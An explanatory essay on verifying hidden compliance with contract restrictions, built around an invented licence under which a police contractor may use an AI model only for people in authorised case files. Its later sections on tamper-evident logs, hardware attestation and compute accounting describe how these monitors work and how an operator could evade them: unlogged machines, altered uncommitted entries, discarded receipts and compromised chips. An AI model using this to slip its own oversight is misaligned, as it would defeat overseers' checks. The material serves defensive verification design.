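# Third-party verification of contractual restrictions that outsiders cannot observe

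## The problem of a promise that no outsider can see kept

A restriction, which lawyers also call a covenant, is a contractual promise not to do something, or to do it only under stated conditions. For example, borrowers promise lenders to keep their debts below a certain level, and companies that license a technology promise to use it only for agreed purposes. A restriction limits the conduct of the restricted party and is meant to benefit the protected party, which is usually the other side of the contract but sometimes people who never signed it, or the public at large.

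The buyer of a bakery can easily see whether the seller has broken a promise not to open another one in the same town. Other restrictions cover what happens inside a building, a database or a computer system, where the restricted party can break its promise for years without anyone outside noticing. Third-party verification is a way to enforce these restrictions. An independent person or body, the reviewer, examines the confidential evidence and reports whether the restricted party complied. Insiders who can lawfully report a breach are another source of the same facts.

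The following case and its figures are invented. An AI company (the provider) licenses a model to a contractor, which operates it for a police agency. The contractor handles 2 million requests a month, none of which the provider can see. It has promised to profile only people named in an authorised case file. For example, it may use the model to piece together a named suspect's movements and contacts, but not those of the suspect's neighbours. The contractor would gain $1 million by breaking the promise undetected. If caught, it would lose that gain and end up $4 million worse off than if it had kept the promise. The promise protects the provider, which does not want its model used to profile people outside those case files, and the people who might be profiled, who have probably never heard of the licence.

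### Observable and verifiable conduct

Conduct is observable if the other party to the contract can see it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to a court or another outside decision-maker at an acceptable cost. *Contracting for Cooperation in Recovery* (Klass, 2007) uses the terms in much the same way, with observability referring to what the parties can detect and verifiability to how easily they can demonstrate it in court.

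The distinction comes from the economics of incomplete contracts, which studies why agreements leave gaps. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Moore and Hart (1988) pointed out that parties often cannot describe future events in enough detail for a court to establish later which occurred. Hart later used his own book as an example, quoted in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005). Anyone can read the book and judge its quality, but neither Hart nor his publisher could easily prove to a court that it met a promised standard. The royalties therefore depended on something easier to prove, such as sales.

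The quality of a book is observable but hard to verify. Klass describes a breach that was verifiable but hard to observe. In 1984 the city of Richmond, Virginia, hired a builder to put up a baseball stadium. The builder failed to fill the concrete tubes supporting the roof with grout, as the contract required, and gave the city false certificates of completion. The city didn't find out for about ten years, until the tubes began to deteriorate and it had evidence to take to court. Klass also gives a hypothetical breach that is neither observable nor verifiable, in which the network wiring inside the walls of an apartment building is faulty. The developer lacks the expertise to notice the bad work, and proving it would mean tearing the walls open.

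The provider cannot see the police contractor's requests, which rules out some remedies that economists have proposed. Scott and Triantis describe a scheme in which the contract price depends on whether demand turned out high or low. Each party tells the court which it was, and the court jails both if their answers differ. Scott and Triantis regard the scheme as unrealistic. In the police case it would fail even if a court were willing to run it, because it requires both parties to know the facts, and the provider doesn't know what the contractor requested.

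Verifiability is also a matter of degree. Civil courts weigh both sides' evidence and decide which account is more probable, so a plaintiff can win without certainty. Lind and Nyström (2007), in *“Observable” and “verifiable”*, imagine a professor who concludes from updated handouts, better student evaluations and colleagues' remarks that one of two lecturers worked much harder than the other. A court could consider most of the same evidence, and the parties could obtain the rest by keeping log files or installing cameras beforehand. They argue that conduct stays unverifiable only when the parties decided in advance that proof was not worth obtaining.

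That seems largely right for the police contractor, since records of its requests can exist if somebody insists on them before signing. But Lind and Nyström count mainly the cost of equipment. Records of police requests name suspects and witnesses, and a provider able to read them all would hold secrets that the agency may be unable to share. Much of the problem with proving compliance here is that it exposes these secrets, and cheaper cameras or log files will not reduce that exposure.

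### Why an ordinary lawsuit fails

Scott and Triantis note that a plaintiff who sues for breach of contract must prove an enforceable promise, a failure to perform it and the amount of the damage. The provider can prove the promise by producing the licence, but it has no evidence of the failure. Courts make defendants hand over documents only after a suit has begun, and a provider that has never heard of any profiling has no reason to sue. Even with evidence, it would struggle to quantify its own loss, because most of the harm falls on the people profiled.

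Those people may have no claim of their own. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held by 8 votes to 0 that certain clinics and hospitals, most of them serving the poor, had no right to sue drug manufacturers that charged them more than the price ceilings set for their benefit (SCOTUSblog). The parties to a private licence might be able to grant outsiders such a right expressly, but someone profiled in secret would not know to use it.

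Scott and Triantis observe, about legal error generally, that lawsuits deter breach even when courts make mistakes, provided that a party is more likely to be held liable after breaking its promise than after keeping it. When a breach is hidden, a contractor that profiles people and one that does not are about equally unlikely to be sued, so the $4 million penalty has almost no effect on what either does.

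Klass describes a company that made this calculation in writing. In the early 1980s Alabama signed 22 oil and gas leases with Exxon. The leases barred Exxon from deducting many of the usual costs from its royalty payments and required it to file reports showing how it had calculated the payments. A jury later found that in 1993 Exxon had planned to take the forbidden deductions. Executives argued in a memo that the state's inexperienced staff, already busy with an audit of Shell, were unlikely to notice. If they did, Exxon would owe the shortfall plus 12 percent annual interest. The trial court concluded that Exxon saw the scheme as a "cost-free, risk-free option" and upheld punitive damages for fraud. That ruling was still on appeal when Klass wrote.

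Adding a second promise, to report honestly or to keep records, helps less than one might expect. Suppose the police contractor must certify each month that it has profiled nobody outside the case files, and it certifies falsely. The provider can prove the certificate false only by proving the profiling. If it can do that, it can already recover for breach of the original restriction, and the false certificate has done it little harm. Klass calls this a catch-22, and a version of it applies to a contractor that keeps no records. The provider can easily prove that the records are missing, but not that they would have revealed a breach.

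Klass accepts that a plaintiff can sometimes recover for delay or extra legal costs, but doubts that these sums deter enough. Klass proposes a remedy that does not depend on proven loss, such as a penalty or punitive damages. Most American states did not let parties write either into a contract when Klass was writing. Some courts also refuse to treat a false report required by a contract as fraud. The Virginia Supreme Court refused in the stadium case, which left the builder with little to lose by filing false certificates.

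### Three ways to respond

The protected party can accept the restricted party's own certification, inspect for itself, or send in an independent reviewer. The US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, has used all three to check whether its contractors protect sensitive government information on their computers. The contractors have a duty to do something rather than to refrain from something, but outsiders find it just as hard to see whether they have complied.

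The protected party learns the least from a certificate. It learns that someone was prepared to sign, and it gains a written statement to hold against the signer if the truth comes out. For years the Department of Defense relied on contractors' own statements that they met a federal standard with 110 security requirements. Its Inspector General reported in 2019 that contractors were not implementing the requirements consistently. The department cited that finding in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up its present system of checks. A certificate also costs money if the signer does the work properly. The department estimated that a small firm would spend $37,196 over three years on assessing itself and affirming the result each year.

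Inspection by the protected party reveals far more, and that party has a strong reason to look hard. Under a model contract clause on agricultural investment from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), for example, the contracting authority may send its own inspector or an independent auditor to the company's sites during business hours to look around and question staff. The authority pays for the inspection, must finish it within twelve months, and must keep what it learns confidential and use it for no other purpose. These limits on disclosure and use matter a great deal because the inspecting party cannot unlearn what it sees. In the police case, inspection would mean the provider's staff reading case files.

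The other difficulty is the number of contractors. By October 2024 the Defense Department's own assessment centre had examined 357 entities. The department had about 220,000 contractors and subcontractors, and it acknowledged that it could not visit them all every three years. It also typically scheduled assessments three to six months ahead. That much notice may do little harm when inspectors are checking whether a firm has installed proper security, but a contractor that was secretly profiling people could stop before they arrived.

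An independent reviewer can give the protected party a conclusion without showing it the evidence. Some lenders already work this way. *Private lenders demand for audit* examined clauses in private loan agreements that require a borrower's auditor to tell the lenders directly that it knows of no breach of the financial covenants. The clauses were more common in loans with more lenders, longer terms and more complicated adjustments to reported income, which are plausibly the hardest loans for a lender to monitor alone. The auditor's statement is weaker than a finding that no breach occurred, but it may still expose the auditor to lawsuits.

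Menichini (2008), in *Third Parties, Information Disclosure and Monitoring Incentives*, modelled a loan in which checking the borrower is costly and the lender holds the bargaining power. With only these two parties, the borrower reveals nothing and the market may break down. Adding a third party makes possible a contract with partial disclosure and random checks. The model is about finance, so it suggests how a reviewer could help with an AI licence but doesn't show that one would.

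The Defense Department turned to private assessors because it could not do all the inspecting itself. An approved assessor would examine the contractor's systems and enter the result in a government database, and one result could be used for many contracts. For a small firm, the estimated three-year cost was $104,670, nearly three times that of self-assessment. Only $31,234 of this was for the assessor's time, and most of the rest was for the firm's own managers and outside consultants to prepare for the assessment and take part in it.

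Assessors were also scarce. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations for about 80,000 contractors needing certification, or roughly 870 contractors each, according to a review by Congress's audit office (Smith, 2026, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). In July 2026, four months before the requirement was due to take effect, the department suspended it but kept self-assessment (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Officials cited "significant and often prohibitive burdens" (Holland & Knight, 2026, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*). The Small Business Administration cited compliance costs approaching $600,000 for a single firm. The 2024 estimates were much lower, perhaps partly because they assumed that firms had already paid for the security measures.

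The department suspended the checks because of their burden, so the suspension is poor evidence on whether independent assessors catch more than self-assessment does. Many contractors still appear to want the checks. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey in which about half of all respondents named independent validation as a benefit of certification. Redspin, the firm behind the survey, employs assessors and so has an interest in the answer. By late October a department task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

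The protected party must also trust the reviewer. Under the 2024 rule, the contractor hires the assessor that judges it. A reviewer who is careless, or anxious to be hired again, can report compliance where there was a breach. The protected party may then be worse off than with no report, because it stops looking for breaches.

### Hidden conduct and hidden terms

In the examples so far, the protected party has known what the restricted party promised, but outsiders often do not. The provider in the police case has read the licence but cannot see the requests. An engineer at the contractor may see the requests every day but not have read the licence, and so may see a breach without recognising it. A resident whom the contractor profiles probably knows neither the licence's terms nor what the contractor does.

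The two gaps need different remedies. Publishing the restriction would let the engineer, a journalist or a defence lawyer recognise a breach if they came across one, but it would not let them see the requests. A reviewer can examine the requests, but needs the exact terms to judge them. For example, whether a search about a suspect's neighbour breaks the promise depends on what counts as profiling and who can authorise a case file. Contracts for AI models can leave outsiders unable to see either the terms or the requests. If the reviewer announces that the contractor complied but the terms stay secret, residents learn that the contractor kept some promise about profiling, but not whether that promise covered them.

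## Write the restriction so that a reviewer can test it

The provider and the police contractor could have agreed on what "profiling" means before signing the licence, or left the word vague and argued about it afterwards.

### The cost of drafting and the cost of proof

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, describe this choice as a trade-off between front-end and back-end costs. Front-end costs come from foreseeing what might happen, negotiating what each party should then do, and writing it down, while back-end costs come from proving the facts later. If a seller promises a widget weighing ten pounds, a court need only decide whose evidence of the weight to believe. If the seller promises a widget of "merchantable" quality, the court must also decide what indicates quality, which might be weight, colour or something else. Scott and Triantis call these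 indicators proxies. Parties who draft a precise term choose the proxy themselves instead of leaving the choice to the court, as they would with a vague term.

Leaving a court to decide what a restriction means can be expensive. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Designing Cost-Effective Litigation Through Contract Structure* (2017) cites a 2010 case between Hewlett-Packard and the broadcaster Sky, in which interpreting an outsourcing contract and several related agreements took a trial of nearly a year. The court wrote a 468-page opinion and awarded £200 million. Yet vague terms are common. Of 24,965 contracts that Scott and Triantis searched in a university database, 17 percent contained the phrase "best efforts" and 53 percent the word "reasonable". Their explanation is that parties pay to draft every contract, but pay to prove their case only if a dispute arises and they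 fail to settle it.

A regular review changes this calculation. Suppose that defining "profiling" properly would take $50,000 of lawyers' time, while a trial over the word would cost $2 million but has a 1 percent chance of happening. The expected cost of the trial is $20,000, so the parties save money by leaving the word vague. But a reviewer has to interpret the word every month, whether or not anybody sues. At $5,000 a month, this costs $180,000 over three years, which is more than the definition would have cost.

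*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) models a party that pays both to write a contract and to produce evidence of a breach. In the model, even small drafting costs limit the number of distinct obligations in the contract, and a high-value contract can be as coarse as a low-value one.

Precise wording does little by itself against a hidden breach. Scott and Triantis imagine a seller who can save $200 by giving a widget an ordinary veneer instead of the promised premium one, and who would owe $400 in damages. If a court would hold the seller liable 75 percent of the time after a breach, and less than 25 percent of the time otherwise, the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make the seller perform. But suppose the buyer cannot tell the veneers apart and sues over one widget in ten, whichever veneer it received. Even if the clause were so clear that the court never erred, a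 cheating seller would pay only $40 in damages on average, far less than the $200 saved. Wording that makes the court more accurate does not help the buyer discover a breach, so the clause has to be written for whoever examines the records.

Precision also has a drawback. Scott and Triantis point out that people aim at whatever the contract measures. Baseball teams seldom pay a player per home run, because the player might then swing for one when the team needs something else. A party can also fake the evidence, such as by buying a scale that reads heavy. A vague standard makes both tactics less attractive, because nobody knows in advance which proxy a court will pick. Similarly, in the police case, if the contractor knows that the reviewer will search the records for names, its staff can look up a suspect's neighbour by address.

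### When a high cost of proof helps

Choi and Triantis (2008), in *Completing Contracts in the Shadow of Costly Verification*, argued that the cost of proof, which contract theorists usually treat as an obstacle, can be useful because it discourages weak lawsuits. Their 2010 paper, *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, extended the argument to company takeovers. Takeover agreements often let the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the deal closes, and they rarely define the phrase with a number. A fall in the target's share price would be much easier to check, but the price might fall only because the whole market had fallen, and the buyer could then withdraw for a reason neither side had intended.

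Suppose the buyer has withdrawn and the seller could win $10 million by suing. Suing costs $4 million, and the court decides such cases correctly seven times in ten. A seller whose business is sound can expect to win $7 million, a net gain of $3 million, so it sues. A seller whose business has collapsed can expect to win only $3 million, which is less than the cost, so it does not sue. The cost therefore screens out sellers with bad cases, even though the court makes many mistakes. This works only if the court is right more than half the time, the seller pays before learning the result, and the cost falls between the two expected awards (here, $3 million and $7 million).

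The seller must also know whether its own case is good. The provider in the police case does not know whether the contractor has profiled anyone. With the same figures, a provider that put the chance of a breach at 5 percent would lose $0.8 million on average by suing. It would sue only if it put the chance above 25 percent, and it would then sue an innocent contractor as readily as a guilty one. The cost of proof deters suits based on weak suspicions, but the strength of a suspicion may have little to do with whether a breach occurred.

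The takeover example suggests a way around this. The buyer can walk away, so the seller, which knows the truth, has to sue. A licence could similarly let the provider suspend the model whenever the reviewer cannot confirm compliance, leaving the contractor to pay for proof if it wants the service back. A contractor that kept its promise would have good reason to pay, much more than one that broke it. The risk is that the provider suspends the service for another reason, such as to extract a higher price, and the police lose a tool in the middle of an investigation. Lenders have a similar power when they can demand early repayment because they doubt they will be repaid. Scott and Triantis note that the law requires them to act in good faith, so they cannot call in a loan merely to lend the money again at a higher rate.

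Choi and Triantis add that a precisely worded term works as a screen just as a vague one does if the facts are expensive to establish. Their example is a promise of confidentiality, which is easy to write, though proving a breach may be very expensive. A drafter therefore has to consider what evidence a term requires as well as whether its wording is clear.

### Four kinds of term

In Corrao and colleagues' model, a party can prove a breach only with evidence that could not exist if the promise had been kept. A record that a compliant contractor could also have produced therefore does not prove a breach. The table applies this test to four terms that a police licence might contain.

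| Kind of term | Example | Evidence that would settle compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Profile no more than 1,000 people a month | A complete count, and a rule for counting the same person twice |
| Ban on an act | Make no search about anyone whom an open case file does not name | Every search, matched against the case files open at the time |
| Ban on a purpose | Do not use the model for general surveillance | The searches, plus messages and interviews that show why staff made them |
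| Promise to obey the law | Comply with all privacy laws | The facts, plus a court's or regulator's view of what the law required |

A numerical threshold leaves the least to interpret. In one of the few cases where a court found a material adverse change, the agreement set a threshold of $50,000, so the court only had to find that a lost customer was worth at least that much. But a number can stop measuring what the parties cared about. Scott and Triantis describe a fuel contract between Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil that tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for crude oil. After the government began regulating prices in the 1970s, the published price no longer followed the market, and the court refused to choose a substitute. The parties could have avoided this by adding the words "or any other appropriate index". Checking a number may also require confidential information, such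 as what other customers paid when a seller has promised a buyer the lowest price that any customer pays.

If a restriction bans an act, a single record can prove a breach, since a contractor that kept to the case files would have no record of searching for the neighbour. Proving compliance is harder, because a reviewer needs a complete set of records to show that the act never happened.

A ban on use for a particular purpose often fails the test of Corrao and colleagues. An officer looking for a witness and an officer spying on a former partner may type the same request. The reviewer then has to work out why the officer made the request, and the people who know may have strong reasons to lie.

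A reviewer can check a promise to obey the law only where the law is settled. If lawyers disagree about whether a search was legal, the reviewer must either give a legal opinion or wait for a court to rule in another case. If no law forbids the police from profiling a suspect's neighbours, the promise does not protect the neighbours. It mainly gives the provider a remedy under the contract for conduct that was already illegal.

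### Loan covenants and field-of-use licences

Real contracts mix these terms. A credit agreement of the software company Dynatrace has consecutive clauses on compliance with laws, books and records, inspection rights and the use of the borrowed money. It also has a clause on certificates, which are the usual way for a borrower to report on its covenants.

In one common form, a senior officer signs a compliance certificate with each set of quarterly statements and each annual audit report, according to Law Insider, an online collection of contract clauses. Law Insider's *Certificate of Financial Officer* requires the officer to state whether the borrower is in default and to show the calculations behind the financial covenant. The officer must also report any change in accounting rules that materially affects those calculations, since such a change could move a borrower into or out of compliance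 even if its business had not changed. The lender can redo the calculations from the accounts, and an auditor has usually checked the annual accounts.

An auditor's help is largely limited to the accounts. In a credit agreement of the retailer Mattress Firm, which Law Insider reproduces, the accounting firm reports only on defaults that concern a financial or accounting covenant. Similarly, PCAOB's *AS 3305*, issued by the US regulator of company auditors, allows an auditor to report on compliance with parts of a contract that relate to the audited financial statements. An accountant examines other kinds of compliance under a separate standard, PCAOB's *AT Section 601*. An annual audit of the police contractor's finances would therefore not show whom the contractor had profiled.

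An auditor can check some restrictions on use, such as limits on how a borrower spends the proceeds of selling property, because the payments leave a trail. O'Reilly's *AU-C 806 Reporting on Compliance with Aspects of Contractual Agreements* lists these limits alongside dividend limits and minimum financial ratios. Certificates can also cover promises that involve no number. In First National's *Compliance Certificate*, a form from a Canadian lender, the borrower's chief financial officer certifies that the borrower has kept certain assets ring-fenced, or separate from the rest of its business. The officer must first have read the relevant terms and looked into the facts, but a lender cannot check the answer by recalculating a figure.

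A field-of-use licence permits a company to use a technology for some purposes and not others. Suppose an inventor licenses an enzyme for laundry detergent but not for food. The licensee's records will often show quantities and customers but rarely purposes. A reviewer can compare the amount of enzyme the factory made with the total in detergent sold, stock and waste. If 400 kilograms are missing, the licensee needs to explain where they went. The licence can make this check easier by limiting sales to named products and requiring a record of every batch.

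Similarly, the Taco Bell franchise agreement that Scott and Triantis examined requires the franchisee to pay 5.5 percent of its gross sales and deliver annual reports with an accountant's signed opinion. The company has broad rights to inspect the books and the restaurant, and if the reported sales are wrong, the franchisee pays interest, administrative charges and the cost of the inspection. The agreement also forbids any use of the restaurant that neither it nor the company manual expressly authorises. A list of permitted uses is easier to test than a list of forbidden purposes, because the reviewer only has to check whether the use is on the list.

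These comparisons apply only partly to the police contractor. Taco Bell can learn a lot about a restaurant by sending someone to eat there, but a reviewer can't observe the contractor's use of the model that way. Enzyme used in food is no longer available for detergent, but a model's answer about a suspect can be used again for another purpose. The reviewer therefore has no quantities to reconcile unless the licence requires the contractor to record every request.

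### Words about states of mind

Adding "intentionally" to a restriction can make it much harder to test. The search about the neighbour breaks a promise not to profile outsiders. But if the contractor promises only not to profile them intentionally, the reviewer must find out whether the officer mistyped a name, misread the case file or knew what the search would show. That may require private messages and interviews. The wording may also leave managers who avoid finding out what their staff do safer than managers who check. When software generates the requests, it may also be unclear whose intention counts.

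It is fair to want the word, because the contractor handles 2 million requests a month, and if it got one in 100,000 wrong by accident, it would break a strict promise 20 times. But the parties can deal with accidents when they set the remedy. Choi and Triantis describe an agreement that did this, under which Hexion was to buy Huntsman, a chemical company, for $10.6 billion. Hexion would owe $325 million for certain breaches, but its liability had no cap for a "knowing and intentional breach of any covenant". When the deal failed, the judge criticised Hexion for choosing and influencing experts to get an opinion that would let it withdraw. A court can examine such conduct with witnesses and cross-examination. In the police case, the reviewer could report every search that broke the rule and leave a court to decide which were deliberate and deserve a heavier penalty.

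### Duties that support the restriction

A reviewer needs records to test a restriction, so the contract should name the records the contractor must keep and state what happens if they are missing. Under the ordinary rules, the provider has to prove the breach, so a lack of evidence hurts the provider. Scott and Triantis illustrate this with a buyer that ordered "chicken", received a lower grade than it expected, and sued. The court found the word vague and ruled against the buyer because it had not proved that both sides intended the buyer's meaning.

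Parties can shift this burden by contract. Scott and Triantis found many contracts with such clauses, including a technology licence. They found no direct authority on whether courts would enforce them, but believed courts would if the clauses were reasonable. The police licence could treat a search with no case number as a breach unless the contractor shows otherwise. It could do the same when the contractor destroys a record or keeps the reviewer out. This deals with Klass's catch-22, in which the provider can prove that records are missing but not what they would have revealed. A contractor would gain little by obstructing a review to hide a breach, because the breach would then be presumed.

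Subcontractors create another gap, because a firm that never signed the licence is generally not bound by it, and the contractor could hand the forbidden searches to such a firm. The contract can require the contractor to impose the same terms on subcontractors, including the reviewer's access, and to answer for their breaches as if they were the contractor's own. Shipping law has long had a comparable rule. If a shipper hands over goods in good condition to one carrier and receives them damaged from another, courts presume that the last carrier did the damage, so the shipper, who saw nothing of the journey, does not have to work out where it happened.

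### The police clause, redrafted

A first draft of the restriction might read: "The Contractor shall not intentionally use the Model to profile anyone not named in an authorised case file, and shall comply with all applicable laws." This draft does not define profiling, or specify who can authorise a case file or how anyone would prove intent. A testable version could read as follows.

1. The Contractor shall not submit a request about the location, movements, contacts or habits of a person, whether identified by name, address, telephone number, vehicle or image, unless an open case file names that person as a subject. This applies whatever the Contractor intended.
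2. A case file is open from the time an officer on the agreed list signs it until its expiry date, which must fall within 90 days.
3. The Contractor shall record the time, user, full text, answer, case number and subject of every request.
4. If the Contractor fails to keep a record or obstructs the Reviewer's access to it, the request counts as a breach of term 1 unless the Contractor proves otherwise within ten working days.
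5. The Contractor shall bind its subcontractors to these terms and answer for their breaches as its own.
6. The Contractor shall not otherwise use the Model to build up a picture of a person whom no open case file names. This includes, but is not limited to, combining answers about several subjects.

Software can compare all 2 million requests with the case files, and the reviewer can then read a sample to check whether the text of each request concerns the subject recorded. The signature requirement in term 2 is about as precise as a term can be, because compliance depends on a particular piece of evidence.

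Term 6 is deliberately vague because nobody can list every way of assembling a profile. Adams Drafting's *Some Thoughts on Akorn v. Fresenius* advises using vagueness only where one cannot be specific. The words "but is not limited to" matter because courts often read a general phrase as covering only things similar to the examples beside it. Scott and Triantis cite a lease that let the landlord evict "for good cause" and gave examples such as unpaid rent and damage. The court held that keeping a dog, though it breached the lease, was not good cause. Since term 6 calls for judgement, the reviewer should report on it separately from the terms that software can check.

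The new clause still has several gaps. An officer on the agreed list could sign a case file naming everyone in the street, and every search that followed would comply, because the reviewer would check only that a signature existed and not whether the police had grounds for suspicion. Term 1 does not mention a person's health, beliefs or mood, so a request about those would breach the clause only if it fell under term 6. The contractor could also copy permitted answers into a spreadsheet, or into another company's model, and build the neighbour's profile there. If a request was never recorded, the reviewer would have no sign that it was missing.

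## Keep records that are complete and hard to alter

Term 3 of the redrafted licence requires the contractor to record the details of every request. Before relying on these records, a reviewer needs to consider their integrity, completeness and relevance. Records have integrity if nobody has altered them since the contractor made them. They are complete if they cover every request, and relevant if they bear on what the restriction forbids. Out of 2 million records, the contractor could hand over 1,999,990 unaltered and leave out ten searches about a suspect's neighbour. It could also hand over all 2 million with the times and users but no subjects, and the reviewer could learn almost nothing about profiling from them.

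### How a log reveals alterations

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter changes the hash, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if the contractor alters entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches. Correcting entry 501 creates a mismatch in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. A reviewer who already holds the latest hash can detect the change, but has to work through all the entries between the altered one and the latest.

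A Merkle tree avoids most of that work. In the four-record example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the tree head. Changing any record changes every hash above it, including the tree head.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log of this kind for situations where nobody trusts the party keeping it. It would work like this in the police case.

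1. When an officer submits a request, the contractor adds it to the log, recomputes the tree head, signs it and sends it to the reviewer. This commits the contractor to the contents of the whole log so far, although the reviewer has not seen a single entry.
2. Weeks later, the reviewer picks a number at random, such as 1,204,377, and demands that entry.
3. The contractor supplies the entry and the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the tree head from it. For a log of 2 million entries, this takes at most 21 hashes.
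4. The reviewer does the calculation and compares the result with the tree head received earlier. If the contractor has changed even a house number in the entry, the two will differ.

The contractor might instead return to an old version of the log, drop an awkward entry and build a new tree from there. To catch this, the reviewer can demand proof that the latest tree contains everything an earlier one did. The contractor cannot produce that proof if the two histories conflict. The contractor might also send different tree heads to the reviewer and the provider, so the two should compare the tree heads they receive.

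These checks need little data or computing power. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could prove that the log contained an event using 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the contractor receives less than one request a second on average.

The contractor can still rewrite any entry it has not yet committed to, so if it sent a tree head only once a month, it would have up to a month to alter new entries. Someone also has to demand entries and check them, because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, a log keeper that knows which entries nobody will check can alter those without being caught.

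### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an event submits it correctly. In their design, many separate clients send events to one logger, and each client can check that its own event went in. In the police case, the officer making a forbidden search and the firm keeping the log may both want to hide the search. If the officer uses a machine that isn't connected to the log, every hash in the log will still be correct. Numbering the entries would expose a deletion, but not a search that was never logged. The log would also preserve a false case number if the officer typed one in.

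Evidence of completeness therefore has to come from something the contractor cannot switch off or bypass. Most proposals for this come from research on treaties between states. The broadest survey is Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They separate two tasks, checking that declared computing was what the operator said it was, and checking that there was no undeclared computing. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both:

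- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence gathering

Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a method that works for those projects may miss a single search about a neighbour.

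### Hardware attestation and signed receipts

Hardware attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what software it is running. It relies on secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software, and on a private key stored in the chip that the chip's owner cannot read. The chip hashes its software and signs the hash, which a remote reviewer can compare with the hash of the approved version. If the approved software always logs a request before answering it, the attestation is evidence that every request to that machine left a record.

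Parts of this already work. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose attestation covers the packaged operating system, the permitted configuration and the hashes of the model files. The model starts only after an attested service checks the graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Users rely on this service rather than checking the GPU themselves. The system also ties the connections between its services to one known log, which makes it harder for an operator to substitute another.

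*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses attestation to connect a model to its test results. Protected hardware runs a safety test, signs the score together with a hash of the model, and publishes both in a log. A user who later sends a prompt receives signed evidence linking the prompt and response to the model and its score. In the police case, the test might measure how often the model refuses requests without a case number.

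*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a receipt for each request that records the time, hashes of the query, response and model, the device's identity, and software details. A small security chip signs the receipt, and the system adds it to a hash chain. The paper calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying" because the organisation that produces them also controls the system that could change them. The receipt holds only a hash of the query, so the reviewer would still need the text from the contractor, but could confirm using the hash that it was the original.

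The contractor could also throw a receipt away. Baker and colleagues suggest several defences. One is a counter inside the chip that the operator cannot turn back. If the counter shows 2,000,010 receipts and the contractor produces 2 million, ten are missing. Another is a chip that limits its own functions unless it regularly receives confirmation that its receipts have arrived. Both defences work only on machines that run the approved software. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster that mixes compliant chips with malicious ones that keep no log, and suggest that each chip check the others before working with them.

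All of these methods depend on the security of the chip, which sits in a building that the contractor controls. Chip security has a poor record so far. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020 using a laptop, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Owners often cannot repair a hardware flaw without replacing the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. But that readiness depends on the deployer's cooperation, and Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state. A police contractor is probably much less capable than such a state, though it may have a state agency's help.

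### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that would handle all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip. The guarantee processor could sign statements about the AI chip's work, such as the total computation used to train a model, without revealing the details. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything.

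One feature of the proposal would suit the police licence well. A provider could encrypt a model so that only particular devices could decrypt it, and only with agreed safeguards in place. If those safeguards included the log, the contractor could not run the model without leaving a record. The reviewer would then have less need to search for hidden machines running that model, though the contractor could still use another company's model for the forbidden work.

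No such device existed when Petrie and colleagues wrote. They expected that adequate physical security and verification methods could take several years to develop, and that early versions might have to compromise on both. Everyone involved would also have to trust the factories that make the devices, so Petrie and colleagues called for open designs and close monitoring of the supply chain.

### Compute accounting

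A reviewer can look for missing chip time in the same way that the reviewer in the enzyme example looked for missing kilograms. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could show that it had not secretly trained a large model. It would add up all its verified work and show that too little capacity remained for the forbidden training.

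Suppose the contractor has ten chips, which provide 7,200 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and each request takes one chip 12 seconds. The 2 million recorded requests account for about 6,667 chip-hours. The chips may have been idle for the other 533, but that is enough time for 160,000 more requests. That gap might be acceptable to a reviewer looking for a large training run, which needs a great deal of computing. It is too large for checking the police clause, which forbids even a single 12-second search about the neighbour.

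Real accounts would be much less precise, because a chip can be busy without doing much useful work. Baker and colleagues report that chips may use from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of their computing capacity, depending on the task and the software. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the chips had performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

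Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting. A reviewer can count chip-hours and assume the operator ran its declared work efficiently, but this could make an honest but inefficient operator look guilty. A reviewer can instead estimate the number of operations from power use. The third way is to check whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared work, though an operator might manage to imitate the pattern.

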